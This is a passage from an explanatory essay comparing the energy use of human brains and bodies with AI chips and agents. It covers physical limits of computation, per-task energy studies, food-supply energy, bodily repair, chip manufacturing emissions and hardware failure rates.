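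The commenter spxtr, who works in nanoelectronics, answered the challenge with the example of a commercial coaxial cable 100 metres long. If 1 watt goes in, 94 milliwatts come out and 906 are lost as heat. Shannon's formula for the capacity of a noisy channel gives the cable a maximum rate of 160 billion bits a second. Dividing the heat by the bit rate and the length gives about 0.05 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, a fortieth of Cannell's threshold.

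Cannell pointed out that real cable links use 1 to 5 femtojoules, but according to spxtr, those figures are upper bounds from product listings and include the electronics at each end. The calculation is enough to show that the tile model is not a physical limit, although it is not a measurement and assumes a receiver that extracts every bit the formula allows, far more than practical receivers do. Byrnes also offered an explanation for the coincidence. Putting 500 millivolts into the capacitor formula gives about 1.2 femtojoules per millimetre, near the bottom of Cannell's range, so the match probably reflects the voltage that transistors need.

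Cannell had also calculated that a brain shrunk tenfold at the same power would reach about 1,180 kelvin. One commenter objected that the formula applies only to objects that cool by radiation alone, while blood cools the brain and a heatsink cools a chip. Cannell said that the formula was only a starting point and not central to the argument.

The argument still supports a claim about design. Reliable bits take many times the minimum energy in any circuit people know how to mass-produce, and moving information uses more energy than processing it, as Levy and Calvert also found for the cortex. The brain is probably a good compromise between size, speed and energy for a machine built from cells. In the thread, Cannell described it as "reasonably efficient" in this sense and was not certain that it came close to the thermodynamic limit. The nanometre tiles do not establish a physical limit,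 and without one there is no proof that engineers can't do far better.

The contest's outcome is weaker evidence than it may look, because Gietelink Oldenziel admitted to being unable to assess the physics and promised to reward entries that moved the debate forward, whoever was right. Byrnes, DaemonicSigil, spxtr and Ege Erdil, a co-author of the chip study, each received $150. Gietelink Oldenziel, who had once given a talk on Cannell's view, was much more sceptical of it after the contest.

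### Why the room above the brain matters

Cannell wanted to predict what happens once AI matches people. If the brain falls short of the practical limits by a factor of a million, hardware could still improve a millionfold after AI reached human level. Cannell estimated that this would take perhaps two decades at current rates, though AI might make it much faster by designing its own chips. If the brain is already near those limits, chips will have little room left to improve by the time they match it, and AI should pull ahead more slowly.

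Several participants accepted much of the physics but denied that this conclusion followed. Byrnes noted that if an AI as capable as a person used a thousand times the brain's power, its electricity would still cost less than the local minimum wage. At 10 US cents per kilowatt-hour, the 20 kilowatts it would use would cost $2 an hour. Cannell replied that all the power the world produces, which he put at under 5 terawatts, would run only 250 million such AIs. Another commenter observed that Einstein's brain did not use twice as much power as anyone else's, and said that even a few million human-level AIs thinking a thousand times faster than people sounded "insanely transformative". Cannell agreed that they would be.

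The Landauer limit hardly constrains software. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates how much "effective compute", or computing power adjusted for better algorithms, could grow. It puts the likely gain from chip technology at a factor of about 100 with the current approach, or a million if chips approach the Landauer limit. For software it suggests a factor of a trillion. These estimates are very rough, but even if the real gains were half as many orders of magnitude, a brain with perfect hardware would not be much of a barrier to machines.

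### How far ordinary chips can go

Ho and colleagues estimated an efficiency limit for conventional chips by adding the energy for switching transistors to the energy for charging wires. They assumed that a 4-bit operation takes 30 to 3,000 transistor switches and that future chips could run at 0.1 to 0.6 volts. They sampled from these and similar ranges and got a central estimate of 4,700 trillion 4-bit operations per joule.

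The energy of a multiplication grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, so this equals about 290 trillion 16-bit operations per joule. An H100 performs at most 1.4 trillion, which leaves room for a 207-fold improvement. The paper's summary gives a range of 50- to 1,000-fold. The efficiency of chips of this kind has been doubling about every 2.7 years, and at that pace it would improve 207-fold in 21 years.

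The brain performs 3.5 to 35 trillion synaptic operations per joule. The 4-bit figure, which is the closer match for a synapse, is 130 to 1,300 times higher. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that the brain is within a factor of ten of what conventional hardware can do. Part of the difference arises because Ho and colleagues count mainly the short wires inside the arithmetic circuits and assume that these are representative. A chip that has to fetch its weights from a separate memory would fall well short of their figure, and a synaptic operation may also be equivalent to more than one multiplication.

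### Keeping the weights in place

In-memory chips avoid fetching weights by computing where the weights are stored. One design uses a grid of wires with an adjustable resistor at each crossing. Each resistor's conductance (how easily current flows through it) represents a weight. The chip applies its inputs as voltages along the rows. By Ohm's law, the current through each crossing is the voltage times the conductance, and the currents in each column add together. The grid therefore does all the multiplications and additions for a layer of a neural network at once.

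Analog circuits have the same drawback Cannell described for synapses. Their currents are noisy, and each extra bit of precision takes several times more energy. Cannell estimates that digital circuits become the better choice at about 8 bits of precision.

Yudkowsky cited a claim that analog arithmetic of this sort uses a hundredth of the energy of digital arithmetic. Cannell thought this was about right, but warned that the comparison depends on whether it includes reading the weights from memory. Converting between analog and digital signals also takes energy.

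The measurements of Qwen on the B200 suggest roughly how much energy a real language model could save by keeping its weights in place. In the formula fitted to these measurements, moving the weights takes 9.9 joules per step and each request adds 0.13 joules.

| Requests in the batch | Joules per token | Share spent on moving weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (calculated) | 10.0 | 99% |
| 16 (calculated) | 0.75 | 82% |
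| 512 (measured total) | 0.151 | 13% |

A chip that never moved its weights but was otherwise identical to an ordinary one could cut the energy needed to serve a single user from 20 joules per word to about 0.26, below the 6 joules per word a brain uses while talking. A busy data centre would save only 13%, because batching already avoids most of that movement. These figures are projections from two measurements on an ordinary chip, and an in-memory chip might also save on other data movement. They suggest that in-memory computing would help most in phones, robots and other devices that serve one user at a time.

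Neuromorphic chips imitate the brain more closely. They too keep memory near the computing circuits, and many compute only when a signal arrives. If 5% of the units in a network are active at a given moment, such a chip can skip the work for the other 95%, though it still uses some energy while idle. An ordinary AI chip works best when multiplying large blocks of numbers, zeros included, so it saves much less energy when units are inactive.

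The clearest applications so far are in sensing. Riaz describes event cameras, whose pixels each respond only when the light changes. They use a fraction of the power of a camera that records full frames many times a second, and operators have already used them in space to track debris. The Australian company BrainChip sells a neuromorphic processor for low-power cameras and sensors. Riaz expects chips like these to take over particular jobs from the processors that run today's AI, but not to replace them. That seems right for language models, whose dense arithmetic leaves fewer idle moments in which such chips could save power.

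### Computing without erasing

Every machine described so far erases information as it works, and so does the brain. Some of that erasure is avoidable. An AND gate takes two bits and puts out one. If the output is 0, three different pairs of inputs could have produced it, so the gate has lost information. A reversible gate keeps enough information to run the step backwards. For example, it can leave the first bit as it was and replace the second with a record of whether the two bits differed. Because no information is lost, the Landauer limit sets no minimum on the heat the gate releases.

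In 1973, Charles Bennett began studying how to build whole algorithms from reversible steps, according to *Beyond Number of Bit Erasures*, and later work examined how much time and memory these algorithms need. A reversible computer has to store its intermediate results or spend time undoing them. Takahashi and Hayashi prove that a machine with a supply of blank memory could copy information into it while releasing as little heat as its designer likes. But somebody has to prepare the blank memory, and the lower limit on heat applies again once the accounting includes wiping that memory for reuse.

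Noise is another problem for reversible computers. An ordinary circuit restores each signal to a clean 0 or 1 at every step, which erases small errors before they can grow. Cannell argued that errors would build up in a reversible computer, and that correcting them would mean erasing bits after all. Ho and colleagues exclude reversible designs from their limit because chipmakers would have to redesign their circuits substantially to use them.

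## Who uses less energy to do the same piece of work?

Studies of whole tasks have reached opposite conclusions about whether people or AI cause lower carbon emissions. One estimated that a person writing a page causes up to 1,500 times the emissions of an AI system doing the same. Another found that programming with a language model caused about 33 times the emissions of programming by hand. The studies differed mainly in which emissions they counted as the person's.

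### A writer's share of a carbon footprint

Tomlinson, Black and colleagues (2024), in *The carbon emissions of writing and illustrating are lower for AI*, estimated the emissions from producing a 250-word page. For ChatGPT, they started with an informal online estimate of 0.38 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per query. They then assumed that OpenAI retrained the model every month and spread GPT-3's 552 tonnes of training emissions over 300 million queries, which added 1.84 grams, for a total of about 2.2 grams a page. Their estimate for BLOOM was 1.6 grams.

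The human figure assumes that a US resident causes about 15 tonnes of emissions a year, or 1.7 kilograms for every hour, awake or asleep. It also assumes that a writer produces 300 words an hour, the rate a magazine article gave for Mark Twain. At these rates, a page takes 50 minutes to write and accounts for 1,400 grams of emissions. For a resident of India, who causes 1.9 tonnes a year, the figure is 180 grams.

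Tomlinson and colleagues report that an American writer emits 1,100 times as much as ChatGPT and 1,400 times as much as BLOOM. Dividing the figures in their paper gives only about 640 and 880, though the writer still emits far more. The AI figures are also old, since the result was first posted in March 2023.

Most of the writer's 1,400 grams of emissions does not come from writing. Using a 75-watt laptop for 50 minutes emits 27 grams. If only the laptop were counted, the writer would emit 12 times as much per page as ChatGPT, instead of 640 times.

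The same accounting also applies to the time a person spends prompting. Tomlinson and colleagues note that an American who spends a minute typing a request and a few seconds waiting has a footprint of 30 grams for that time, far more than the AI's. Producing a page with ChatGPT therefore emits about 32 grams in total, one forty-fourth of the 1,400 grams. This figure holds only if the person uses the first draft unchanged.

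Stefan Pauliuk works on life-cycle assessment (LCA), the standard method for adding up a product's environmental effects. In *Flawed 'LCA' study on AI gives false impression about the state-of-the-art*, he expected AI to do better per page but objected to how the study he was criticizing showed it. He argued that holiday travel, home heating and public services are not attributable to writing, although a share of the writer's food and the office space the writer uses might be. He also thought it wrong to compare pages one for one, because a writer's average speed already allows for corrections, while people usually ask an AI for several versions before they keep one.

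Handing those 50 minutes of work to ChatGPT saves far less than 1,400 grams, because the writer still heats the house and drives to the shops. The laptop's 27 grams might be saved, unless the writer uses it for something else in that time, but ChatGPT adds 2.2 grams.

Three of the paper's four authors then joined Shaolei Ren for a more cautious comparison, *Reconciling the contrasting narratives on the environmental impact of large language models* (Ren, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2024). For energy, they counted only the writer's household electricity. An American uses 4,437 kilowatt-hours a year at home, so the 1.67 hours it takes to write 500 words come to 0.85 kilowatt-hours. They estimated that Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta, used 0.0195 kilowatt-hours for the same 500 words, including cooling. The American used 44 times as much as the model, and an Indian resident 3.4 times as much.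 Counting all the energy the US economy uses per person would have raised the American ratio from 44 to about 860.

The gap is much smaller if we leave out household energy use. In 1.67 hours, a person's brain uses 33 watt-hours and their whole body uses 167, while Llama used 19.5. The person therefore uses 1.7 times as much energy as the model if we count only the brain, or 8.6 times as much if we count the whole body.

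Ren and colleagues defend their method by arguing that an employer is "effectively renting a portion of that person's life", and pays a salary that supports all of it rather than just the calories burned in typing. That is a fair reason to hold employers responsible for some of a worker's emissions, but it doesn't show how much. They divide a year's electricity by all 8,760 hours in the year. If work pays for the whole of life, they could just as well have divided it by the 1,760 hours in 220 working days, which would make the human figure about five times as large. The worker would also go on living and using energy if the employer stopped paying for their time.

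*MADP* (2026), a paper on processing invoices with AI, uses a boundary closer to the one Pauliuk wanted. It counts 3.5 kilograms a day for an office worker's commuting, heating, cooling and equipment, or about 0.44 kilograms an hour over an eight-hour day. The table applies each of these boundaries to a 250-word page written at Twain's speed.

| Emissions charged to the writer | Grams per page | Multiple of ChatGPT's 2.2 grams |
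|---|---|---|
| Everything, US resident | 1,400 | 640 |
| All electricity generation, US resident | 400 | 180 |
| Commuting and office | 365 | 170 |
| Everything, resident of India | 180 | 80 |
| Laptop only | 27 | 12 |

The 2025 study that favoured people used problems from Codeforces, a website for programming contests. Its researchers took the human effort from public records and ran the same problems through a language model working as a programmer's assistant. They must have attributed far less than 1.7 kilograms of emissions an hour to the programmer. At that rate, a result of 33 to 1 would mean that the model emitted 56 kilograms on a problem that takes a person an hour. At the US average of 0.39 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, that would take over 140 kilowatt-hours, nearly a thousand times Bahi's figure for a whole coding-agent task.

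The result is possible only if the programmer's energy total includes little more than a computer's use. A 30-watt laptop uses 30 watt-hours in an hour, and 33 times that is about one kilowatt-hour, still more than six times Bahi's figure for a coding agent. The opposite results for writing and programming therefore give little evidence that machines use less energy than people to write but more to program.

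### From a prompt to a finished task

Companies' energy figures for a typical prompt look tiny compared with the energy used in any human work. OpenAI's Altman gave 0.34 watt-hours for an average ChatGPT query, which is what a brain uses in one minute. Google reported a median of 0.24 watt-hours, and Microsoft researchers found a median of 0.31.

But few pieces of work take just one typical prompt. Garland and Heneghan (2026), in *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand*, cite a newspaper article that compared a median query with one second of microwaving and concluded that 100 questions use about as much energy as microwaving one burrito. That calculation should use the mean, because a few requests use far more energy than the rest and raise the mean without moving the median. In Garland and Heneghan's simulation of Australian universities, the most demanding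 10% of requests used about 60% of the electricity.

One user message can also trigger many model calls that the user never sees. Because of both effects, multiplying a typical energy figure per prompt by the number of visible prompts underestimates the total by a factor of about 3.4 at present, and about 15 in a 2030 scenario with heavy agent use. The estimate for a university of 20,000 students is 17.3 megawatt-hours a year, with a range of 3.1 to 47.1. The central figure is about as much energy as 100 human brains use in a year.

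Estimates for agents vary widely, partly because agents reread so much. At each step the program sends the model its instructions, the relevant files and a record of its earlier steps. In *Toward Sustainable Agentic AI*, Ruf, de Mailly Nesle and Detyniecki (2026) had agents repair reported faults in real open-source software, and counted a repair as successful if it passed the project's tests. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-codex succeeded on 81% of 48 tasks and used an estimated 29 watt-hours per attempt. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 69% of 45 tasks and used an estimated 42 watt-hours per attempt. Dividing by the success rates gives 36 and 60 watt-hours per successful repair. These are lower limits, because Ruf and colleagues counted only the energy for tokens the model wrote, and over 99% of the tokens were ones it read.

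Yan, Li and Liu (2026), in *AgentDecarbonizer*, counted the energy used for both reading and writing tokens. They started from an estimate that one long GPT-5 prompt, with 10,000 tokens read and 1,500 written, uses 33.8 watt-hours. They divided this energy in line with OpenAI's prices, assuming that writing a token uses six times as much energy as reading a new one, and that reading a token the server has already processed and stored uses a tenth as much as reading a new one. They estimated total emissions of 6.6 kilograms for 60 varied agent tasks on California's grid on a day in February 2026. At the grid's 2025 average of 208 grams per kilowatt-hour, that corresponds to roughly 530 watt-hours per task.

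The tasks were different, but the methods also give different figures for the same unit of work. Yan and colleagues estimate 10.7 milliwatt-hours for each written token, while Ruf and colleagues estimate 2.4 for GPT-5.3-codex. Both figures are for models whose owners don't publish the necessary measurements. A human brain uses 29 watt-hours in about an hour and a half and 530 watt-hours in about 26 hours, so the range is too wide to say who is more efficient.

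### Metering 220 professional tasks

Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2026), in *Joules-to-GDP*, avoided this problem by running open models on hardware they could meter. They used the 220 public tasks of GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark with five tasks from each of 44 occupations. For example, an accountant draws up the profit and loss of a music tour, a retail investigator turns notes into a report, and a factory supervisor plans a schedule to clear a backlog. An expert had already done each task without AI and recorded the time it took.

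Each of five models worked on 20 tasks at once, as an agent with a terminal and a file editor. The researchers measured the energy used by the AI chips, ordinary processors and memory from the launch of each batch until its last task ended, including waits and failed attempts. They divided the energy used at each moment equally among the tasks still running.

Another model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, then compared each result with the expert's, without being told which was which. A win or a tie counted as a success. The value of a success was the expert's time multiplied by the median wage in that occupation, and a failure was worth nothing, even if part of it was usable. Averages across the benchmark give more weight to occupations that contribute more to the US economy.

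The judge is the weakest part of the design. Human experts reviewed 32 of its decisions and agreed with 23. When Zeinali and colleagues had the same model do every task twice, the judge gave both attempts the same verdict 78% of the time, though some of the differing verdicts reflect real differences between the attempts.

GLM 5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, produced the most valuable work. It used 0.430 megajoules (119 watt-hours) per task and succeeded on 128 of the 220 tasks, or 58%. Google's Gemma 4 31B used 0.097 megajoules (27 watt-hours) per task and produced 56% as much value. The study also reports how many hours of expert time each system saved per megajoule, after subtracting the time the model took. The inverse of this figure is the energy used to save one hour of an expert's time.

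| Model and chips | Megajoules per task | Value of successful work per task | Watt-hours per expert hour saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.2, eight H200s | 0.430 | $74 | 73 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, eight H100s | 0.516 | $68 | 114 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, one H100 | 0.159 | $65 | 38 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, eight H100s | 0.137 | $40 | 44 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, eight H100s | 0.103 | $36 | 34 |
| Gemma 4 31B, eight H100s | 0.097 | $41 | 26 |

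In one hour a brain uses 20 watt-hours, a 30-watt laptop uses 30, and a whole body uses 100. Every model in the table used more energy than the expert's brain, and all but one configuration used less than the expert's body. Gemma used slightly less than the laptop the expert would have used.

Hardware made as much difference as the choice of model. Moving Qwen from one H100 to eight cut the time per task by only 22% and more than tripled the energy, because all eight chips drew power even while the agent waited for its tools. On a single B200, Qwen used 24 watt-hours per hour saved. A busy commercial service would run batches larger than 20, which would probably lower all these figures.

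### A day's work in joules

Suppose a task takes an expert a full seven-hour day. Her brain uses

20 watts × 7 hours × 3,600 seconds per hour = 504,000 joules,

or about 0.5 megajoules. Her body, brain included, uses 2.5 megajoules, and a 30-watt laptop uses 0.76. GLM's average of 0.43 megajoules is lower than all three.

That average is per attempt, but 42% of attempts failed. Dividing by the success rate gives 0.430 / 0.58 = 0.74 megajoules per success. By this measure, GLM uses about 50% more energy than the brain, roughly as much as the laptop, and less than a third as much as the body.

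The comparison still makes the model look too efficient, because most of these tasks took experts less than seven hours. The median was 2.34 hours, but that figure is unweighted, while the 0.43 megajoules is an average weighted by economic importance, so the two shouldn't be divided by each other either. Applying the same economic weights to the study's figures for each type of occupation gives a better match, about 3.2 hours of expert time on the tasks where GLM succeeded.

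| Energy in megajoules | 2.34 hours | 3.2 hours | 7 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| Laptop | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.76 |
| Whole body | 0.84 | 1.15 | 2.52 |
| Whole body and laptop | 1.10 | 1.50 | 3.28 |

If the expert takes 3.2 hours, GLM's 0.74 megajoules per success is about three times the energy her brain uses, two-thirds of what her whole body uses, and half of what her body and laptop use together. These figures leave out the energy used to grow her food, educate her and train the model.

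The comparison also varies widely between jobs. In engineering and architecture, GLM succeeded on 69% of tasks, and those successes were on tasks that had taken experts 6.1 hours. It used 0.72 megajoules per success, a quarter of the 2.9 that an expert's body and laptop would use. In office and administrative work, it succeeded on only 38% of tasks, which raised its energy per success to about 1.6 megajoules, slightly more than the body and laptop used over the experts' 3.3 hours. The first group had only ten tasks and the second had 25, so the exact ratios could easily change with another set of tasks.

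Dividing by the success rate also makes failure look easier to fix than it is. It spreads the energy of failed attempts over the successful ones, but trying again may not work. When Zeinali and colleagues gave GLM four attempts at every task and counted it as done if any attempt succeeded, energy use rose about fourfold, but the value of the work rose by only 26%. Someone would also have had to identify the successful attempt.

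### Cooling, checking and experts who use AI

The meters measured the energy used by the computers, but not by the building or the network. Garland and Heneghan assume that cooling and power conversion multiply the energy by 1.05 to 1.40, and that uneven demand, networking and spare machines add another 31%. If those factors apply here, GLM's 73 watt-hours per expert hour saved would rise to between 100 and 134. GLM would then no longer use less energy than the expert's body, though the energy used by an expert with a laptop falls within that range.

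Human review matters at least as much. If an expert spends half an hour checking each of GLM's results, her body and laptop use 65 watt-hours, more than half of what GLM used to do the task. This also reduces the time saved per task from 1.64 hours to 1.14. Some checking is unavoidable because 42% of the results are worse than an expert's and the model doesn't reliably mark which ones.

Many professionals already use AI, so the study included a second comparison, with experts who had used Anthropic's Claude. These experts took about 23% less time on average, and GLM matched their work only about half as often. GLM's net value per joule fell by 70%, and the time it saved per joule fell by 65%. Zeinali and colleagues attribute a little over half of the fall in value to the experts' better work and the rest to their shorter working time.

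Against these experts, GLM used about 207 watt-hours for each hour saved, clearly more than the 130 that a body and laptop use in an hour. The experts' figure leaves out the energy Claude used, which nobody measured. Different people also did the tasks with and without AI, so some of the change may come from differences between them. Even so, the result suggests that an expert with an AI assistant is much harder to beat on energy than an expert alone.

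If we require reliability, counting a task as done only when at least three of GLM's four attempts match the AI-assisted expert, the value of the work falls to $7.71 per task, which is less than the $7.92 it costs to run the four attempts.

### Price and total demand

Energy has little effect on whether an employer chooses the person or the machine. Zeinali and colleagues estimate that running GLM costs $1.92 per task at Amazon's rental prices for the hardware, which include electricity. At 10 US cents per kilowatt-hour, the 119 watt-hours GLM uses per task cost 1.2 cents, or 0.6% of that. Dividing by the success rate gives a running cost of about $3.30 per successful task, compared with about $128 in wages for an expert doing the same work.

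If GLM used ten times as much energy, the electricity would still cost only 12 cents a task. The half-hour of checking would cost far more, about $20 in wages. An employer could therefore save a lot of money with a machine that uses more energy than the person it replaces.

A buyer also can't judge energy use from the price. GPT-OSS 120B cost and took almost exactly the same per task as GLM, in money and time respectively, but used 68% less energy. Rental charges depend on how long a customer occupies the chips, not on how much power the chips draw. This casts doubt on Yan and colleagues' use of token prices to divide up energy.

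Low prices also encourage people to use more. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates in its April 2026 report, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, that the energy used per AI task has recently fallen tenfold or more a year. Yet in 2025 electricity use grew by 50% at AI-focused data centres and by 17% across all data centres.

New uses explain much of this. If simple AI queries replaced every conventional internet search, they would use less than 4 terawatt-hours a year, under 1% of what data centres use now. But reasoning, video generation and agents can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy per request than simple text. The IEA expects data centres' electricity use to rise from 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 to about 950 in 2030, or from 1.5% to about 3% of the world's electricity demand.

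Eight billion human brains use about 1,400 terawatt-hours of energy a year. They use the same amount however much work people hand over to machines, so data centres' electricity use adds to that total.

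## What do food supply, materials, repair and replacement add to the cost?

The energy figures so far count only the food a person eats and the electricity a computer uses. Growing the food and building the computer also took energy, and both the body and the computer wear out.

### Growing the food

Some defenders of machines measure efficiency starting from sunlight. Plants turn about 1% of the sunlight they receive into chemical energy, and each step up the food chain loses about nine-tenths of that energy, so 0.1% is left after one step. A good solar panel turns 20% of sunlight into electricity, and the grid delivers about nine-tenths of that, or 18%. By this measure, solar power would be 180 times as efficient as food, and more pessimistic assumptions raise that ratio to over a thousand.

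The tenfold loss doesn't belong in that calculation for someone who eats plants. It arises because an animal turns only about a tenth of its feed into flesh that another animal can eat, and uses the rest to keep warm and move. When a person eats bread, the energy she uses to keep warm and move is what the comparison is meant to count, so only a little is lost at that step, in digestion. Without the tenfold loss, the gap shrinks to a factor of 18. The loss does apply to the meat in a person's diet, and for beef it is well over tenfold.

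However, 1% is too high for a real field. Wheat yields about 3.5 tonnes a hectare worldwide, and a kilogram contains about 14 megajoules, so a square metre produces 5 megajoules of grain a year. The same square metre receives about 5,400 megajoules of sunlight, so the grain stores 0.09% of it. The share is this low because much of the plant is straw and the field is bare or barely green for part of the year. The panel's advantage is therefore about 200-fold, so the original estimate was roughly right, although its reasoning was wrong. The advantage is less than half that if the gaps between rows of panels are counted as well.

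We can learn little from this comparison of land about the energy that people have to supply. Sunlight is free, but data centres run on grid electricity, and in most countries a lot of that comes from coal and gas. The fuel and electricity needed to get a joule of food onto a plate is a more useful measure. Martin Heller and Gregory Keoleian, of the University of Michigan, estimated in 2000 that the US food system used about 7.3 joules, mostly from fossil fuels, for every joule of food it supplied. Home refrigerators and kitchens accounted for nearly a third of this and farms for only about a fifth. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization estimated in 2011 that food used 95 exajoules (95 × 10¹⁸ joules) a year worldwide, about 30% of all the energy people use. Dividing that by the world's food supply gives about 3 joules per joule of food.

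Counting the energy used to supply food and electricity clearly widens GLM 5.2's advantage over the expert at the American ratio, but leaves it about the same at the worldwide ratio. Without the supply chains, the expert in the previous section used twice as much energy as GLM. GLM used 0.74 megajoules of electricity for each professional task it completed successfully, and a power station that converts 40% of its fuel into electricity would burn 1.85 megajoules to supply it. Over 3.2 hours, the expert's body used 1.15 megajoules of energy from food and her laptop used 0.35 megajoules of electricity. Supplying both takes about 9.3 megajoules at the American ratio, five times as much as GLM, and about 4.3 megajoules at the worldwide ratio, a little over twice as much.

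These are average costs. Of the 9.3 megajoules, giving the task to GLM would save only the laptop's share.

### Repair in the body

A body's 100 watts already include the energy used for most of its maintenance. *The distribution of cellular turnover in the human body* (Sender and Milo, 2021) combined the number, mass and lifespan of every major cell type, and found that an adult replaces about 330 billion cells a day, weighing about 80 grams in total. Nearly 90% of them are blood cells. Red blood cells account for about 200 billion a day, according to *The Red Blood Cell–Liver Axis*, which divides the 25 trillion in circulation by their lifespan of 120 days.

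Other published totals are far lower. *Incomplete Healing as a Cause of Aging* gives 10 billion cells a day, but that figure covers cells that die by apoptosis, a kind of orderly self-destruction, and the paper compares them only with cells that have a nucleus, which excludes red blood cells.

The 330 billion cells replaced each day are about 1% of the body's roughly 30 trillion. Mark Fischetti calculates in Scientific American that 80 to 100 days of replacement is "the equivalent of a new you", but this counts cells rather than mass. At 80 grams a day, replacing 70 kilograms would take well over two years. Even that average is misleading, because the same small cells are replaced repeatedly while fat and muscle cells last for years or decades.

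The body also repairs cells without replacing them. An adult makes and breaks down roughly 300 grams of protein a day, several times what most people eat, and reuses most of the amino acids. Making a gram of protein takes about 4 kilojoules, so protein production uses about 14 of the body's 100 watts. Each cell's DNA suffers tens of thousands of small injuries a day. When one of the two strands is damaged, enzymes can cut out the bad stretch and rebuild it from the other strand, because each strand's sequence determines the other's. Damage to both strands at the same place is much harder to fix correctly.

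The brain mostly uses this second method, keeping its cells and replacing their molecules. Neurons, like heart muscle cells, lose the ability to divide early in life, and most of a person's neurons are as old as the person. *The Distribution of Cellular Turnover in the Human Body*, from the University of Virginia, notes that such cells may last a lifetime "although the components making them up still change". A likely reason for keeping neurons is that what someone has learned lies in the connections between them. A replacement would have to grow a fibre to the right places and set thousands of synapses to the right strengths, with nothing to copy them from.

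The brain does replace some of its supporting cells. *The Lifespan and Turnover of Microglia in the Human Brain* dated microglia, the brain's resident immune cells, from the carbon-14 in their DNA. Nuclear tests in the mid-twentieth century sharply raised the amount of carbon-14 in the air, and it has been falling since, so the level in a cell's DNA shows roughly when the cell formed. About 28% of microglia were replaced each year, and their average age was 4.2 years.

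The brain's 20 watts include the energy it uses for upkeep. That share is hard to estimate because the energy left after signalling is used both to hold each neuron's voltage steady and to make new proteins and membranes.

The hourly figure leaves out other resources needed for repair. Dividing a year of the body's energy use by working hours alone raises the figure about fivefold, to 500 watt-hours for each hour of work. Sleep is necessary and takes up about a third of the day. The 100 watts also leaves out the hospitals, laboratories and drug factories that medicine relies on when the body can't repair itself.

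The body's ability to repair itself also declines with age. *Lung–Kidney Axis, Aging, and Cell Turnover* describes ageing as an accumulation of damage that affects the body's defence and repair systems, with changes beginning around the third decade of life. People lose muscle fibres faster after 60. Self-repair works well over a forty-year career, but nobody has found a way to sustain it indefinitely.

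### What goes into an AI chip

Chips can't repair themselves, so their materials and manufacture have to be counted separately. *Life-Cycle Emissions of AI Hardware* (2025), a study of five of Google's AI chips, was the first to publish an AI chip's manufacturing emissions. For *More than Carbon* (2025), Falk, Ekchajzer and colleagues then took apart an Nvidia A100, the most widely used chip for training AI from 2020 until late 2023. They ground up the parts, burned off the plastic, dissolved the rest in acid and identified the elements from the light each gave off in a hot plasma.

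*From FLOPs to Footprints* (Falk, Corrêa and colleagues, 2025) reports the same measurements. The A100 contains 32 elements. About 90% of it is heavy metals, chiefly copper, with only traces of precious metals. The 1.5-kilogram card includes a heatsink, which carries heat away from the chip and is 98% copper.

Making an A100 emits about 128 kilograms of carbon dioxide equivalent, 82% of it from the processor and its memory. The best figures for newer chips come from the manufacturer, Nvidia. Its *Product Carbon Footprint (PCF) Summary for HGX H100* gives 1,312 kilograms for a board with eight H100s, or 164 per chip. For the B200, Nvidia gives 2,274 kilograms per board, or 284 per chip, about half of it from memory.

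Emissions per chip have therefore risen by 73% in one generation, but the B200 also does more work. Nvidia rates the H100 board at 16 quadrillion 16-bit operations a second and the B200 board at 36 quadrillion. Emissions for each quadrillion operations a second fell by 23%, from 82 kilograms for the H100 board to 63 for the B200 board.

*The Rising Unsustainability of AI Graphics Cards Production* (Morand, Névéol and Ligozat, 2026) covers a longer period. It estimates production emissions for Nvidia's workstation cards released since 2013 from the size of the processor and the amount of memory. The estimate rose from about 50 kilograms a card to about 200. Part of that rise may come from the method, which assumes that a gigabyte of memory takes up the same area of silicon every year, although chipmakers have been packing it more tightly. For the H100's memory, the method gives 176 kilograms,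 while Nvidia's own count gives 68. The upward trend is still right, since Nvidia's figures also rise.

Morand and colleagues estimate that making all the AI cards Nvidia sold in the year to September 2024 caused 698,000 tonnes of emissions. They describe this as the yearly allowance of about 700,000 people in a world that keeps within safe climate limits. The electricity that data centres used in 2025 would cause about 190 million tonnes at the US average emissions per kilowatt-hour, so the estimate for making the cards is well under 1% of that.

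Measuring only carbon emissions understates the harm done by manufacturing. When Falk and colleagues assessed the training of GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, they found that using the hardware, including the electricity it consumed, caused 97% of the contribution to climate change, but manufacturing it caused 71% of the depletion of metals and minerals and 94% of the cancer-related toxicity. Most of the toxicity comes from mining and refining copper for the heatsink. *Expert Assessment* (2025) lists acid drainage from mines and heavy metal contamination among the effects of copper production. An ordinary server contains about a kilogram of copper.

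Water is less well documented. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) uses an estimate of 3 millilitres of manufacturing water for each hour of a chip's four-year life, or about 105 litres per chip. It warns that such numbers are rough because chipmakers don't disclose the data. For GPT-4, use accounted for 86% of the water.

### How often hardware fails

Suppose a part works for an average of *m* hours before it fails, and a job needs *n* such parts to work at the same time. If the failures are independent, the job will stop about every

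*m* / *n*

hours. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on communication between AI chips, applies this to network links. A link that lasts five years on average sounds reliable, but a cluster with 100,000 of them loses one every 26 minutes.

The chips in a training run work in step, so when one fails, the others usually sit idle until a person or program deals with the failure. When Meta trained Llama 3 on about 16,000 H100 chips in 2024, the run had 419 unplanned interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Problems with the AI chips or their memory caused 59% of them. With eight chips to a server, all 419 interruptions work out to about 3.8 a day for every 1,000 servers.

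A later job at Meta, which ran repeatedly on about 32,000 chips, was steadier. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers, 78% of them caused by hardware. Faulty processors had been the leading cause, but Meta's engineers had cut their share to 7%, and memory problems were now the most common at 23%. Despite the interruptions, the job spent 95 to 97% of its time on useful training.

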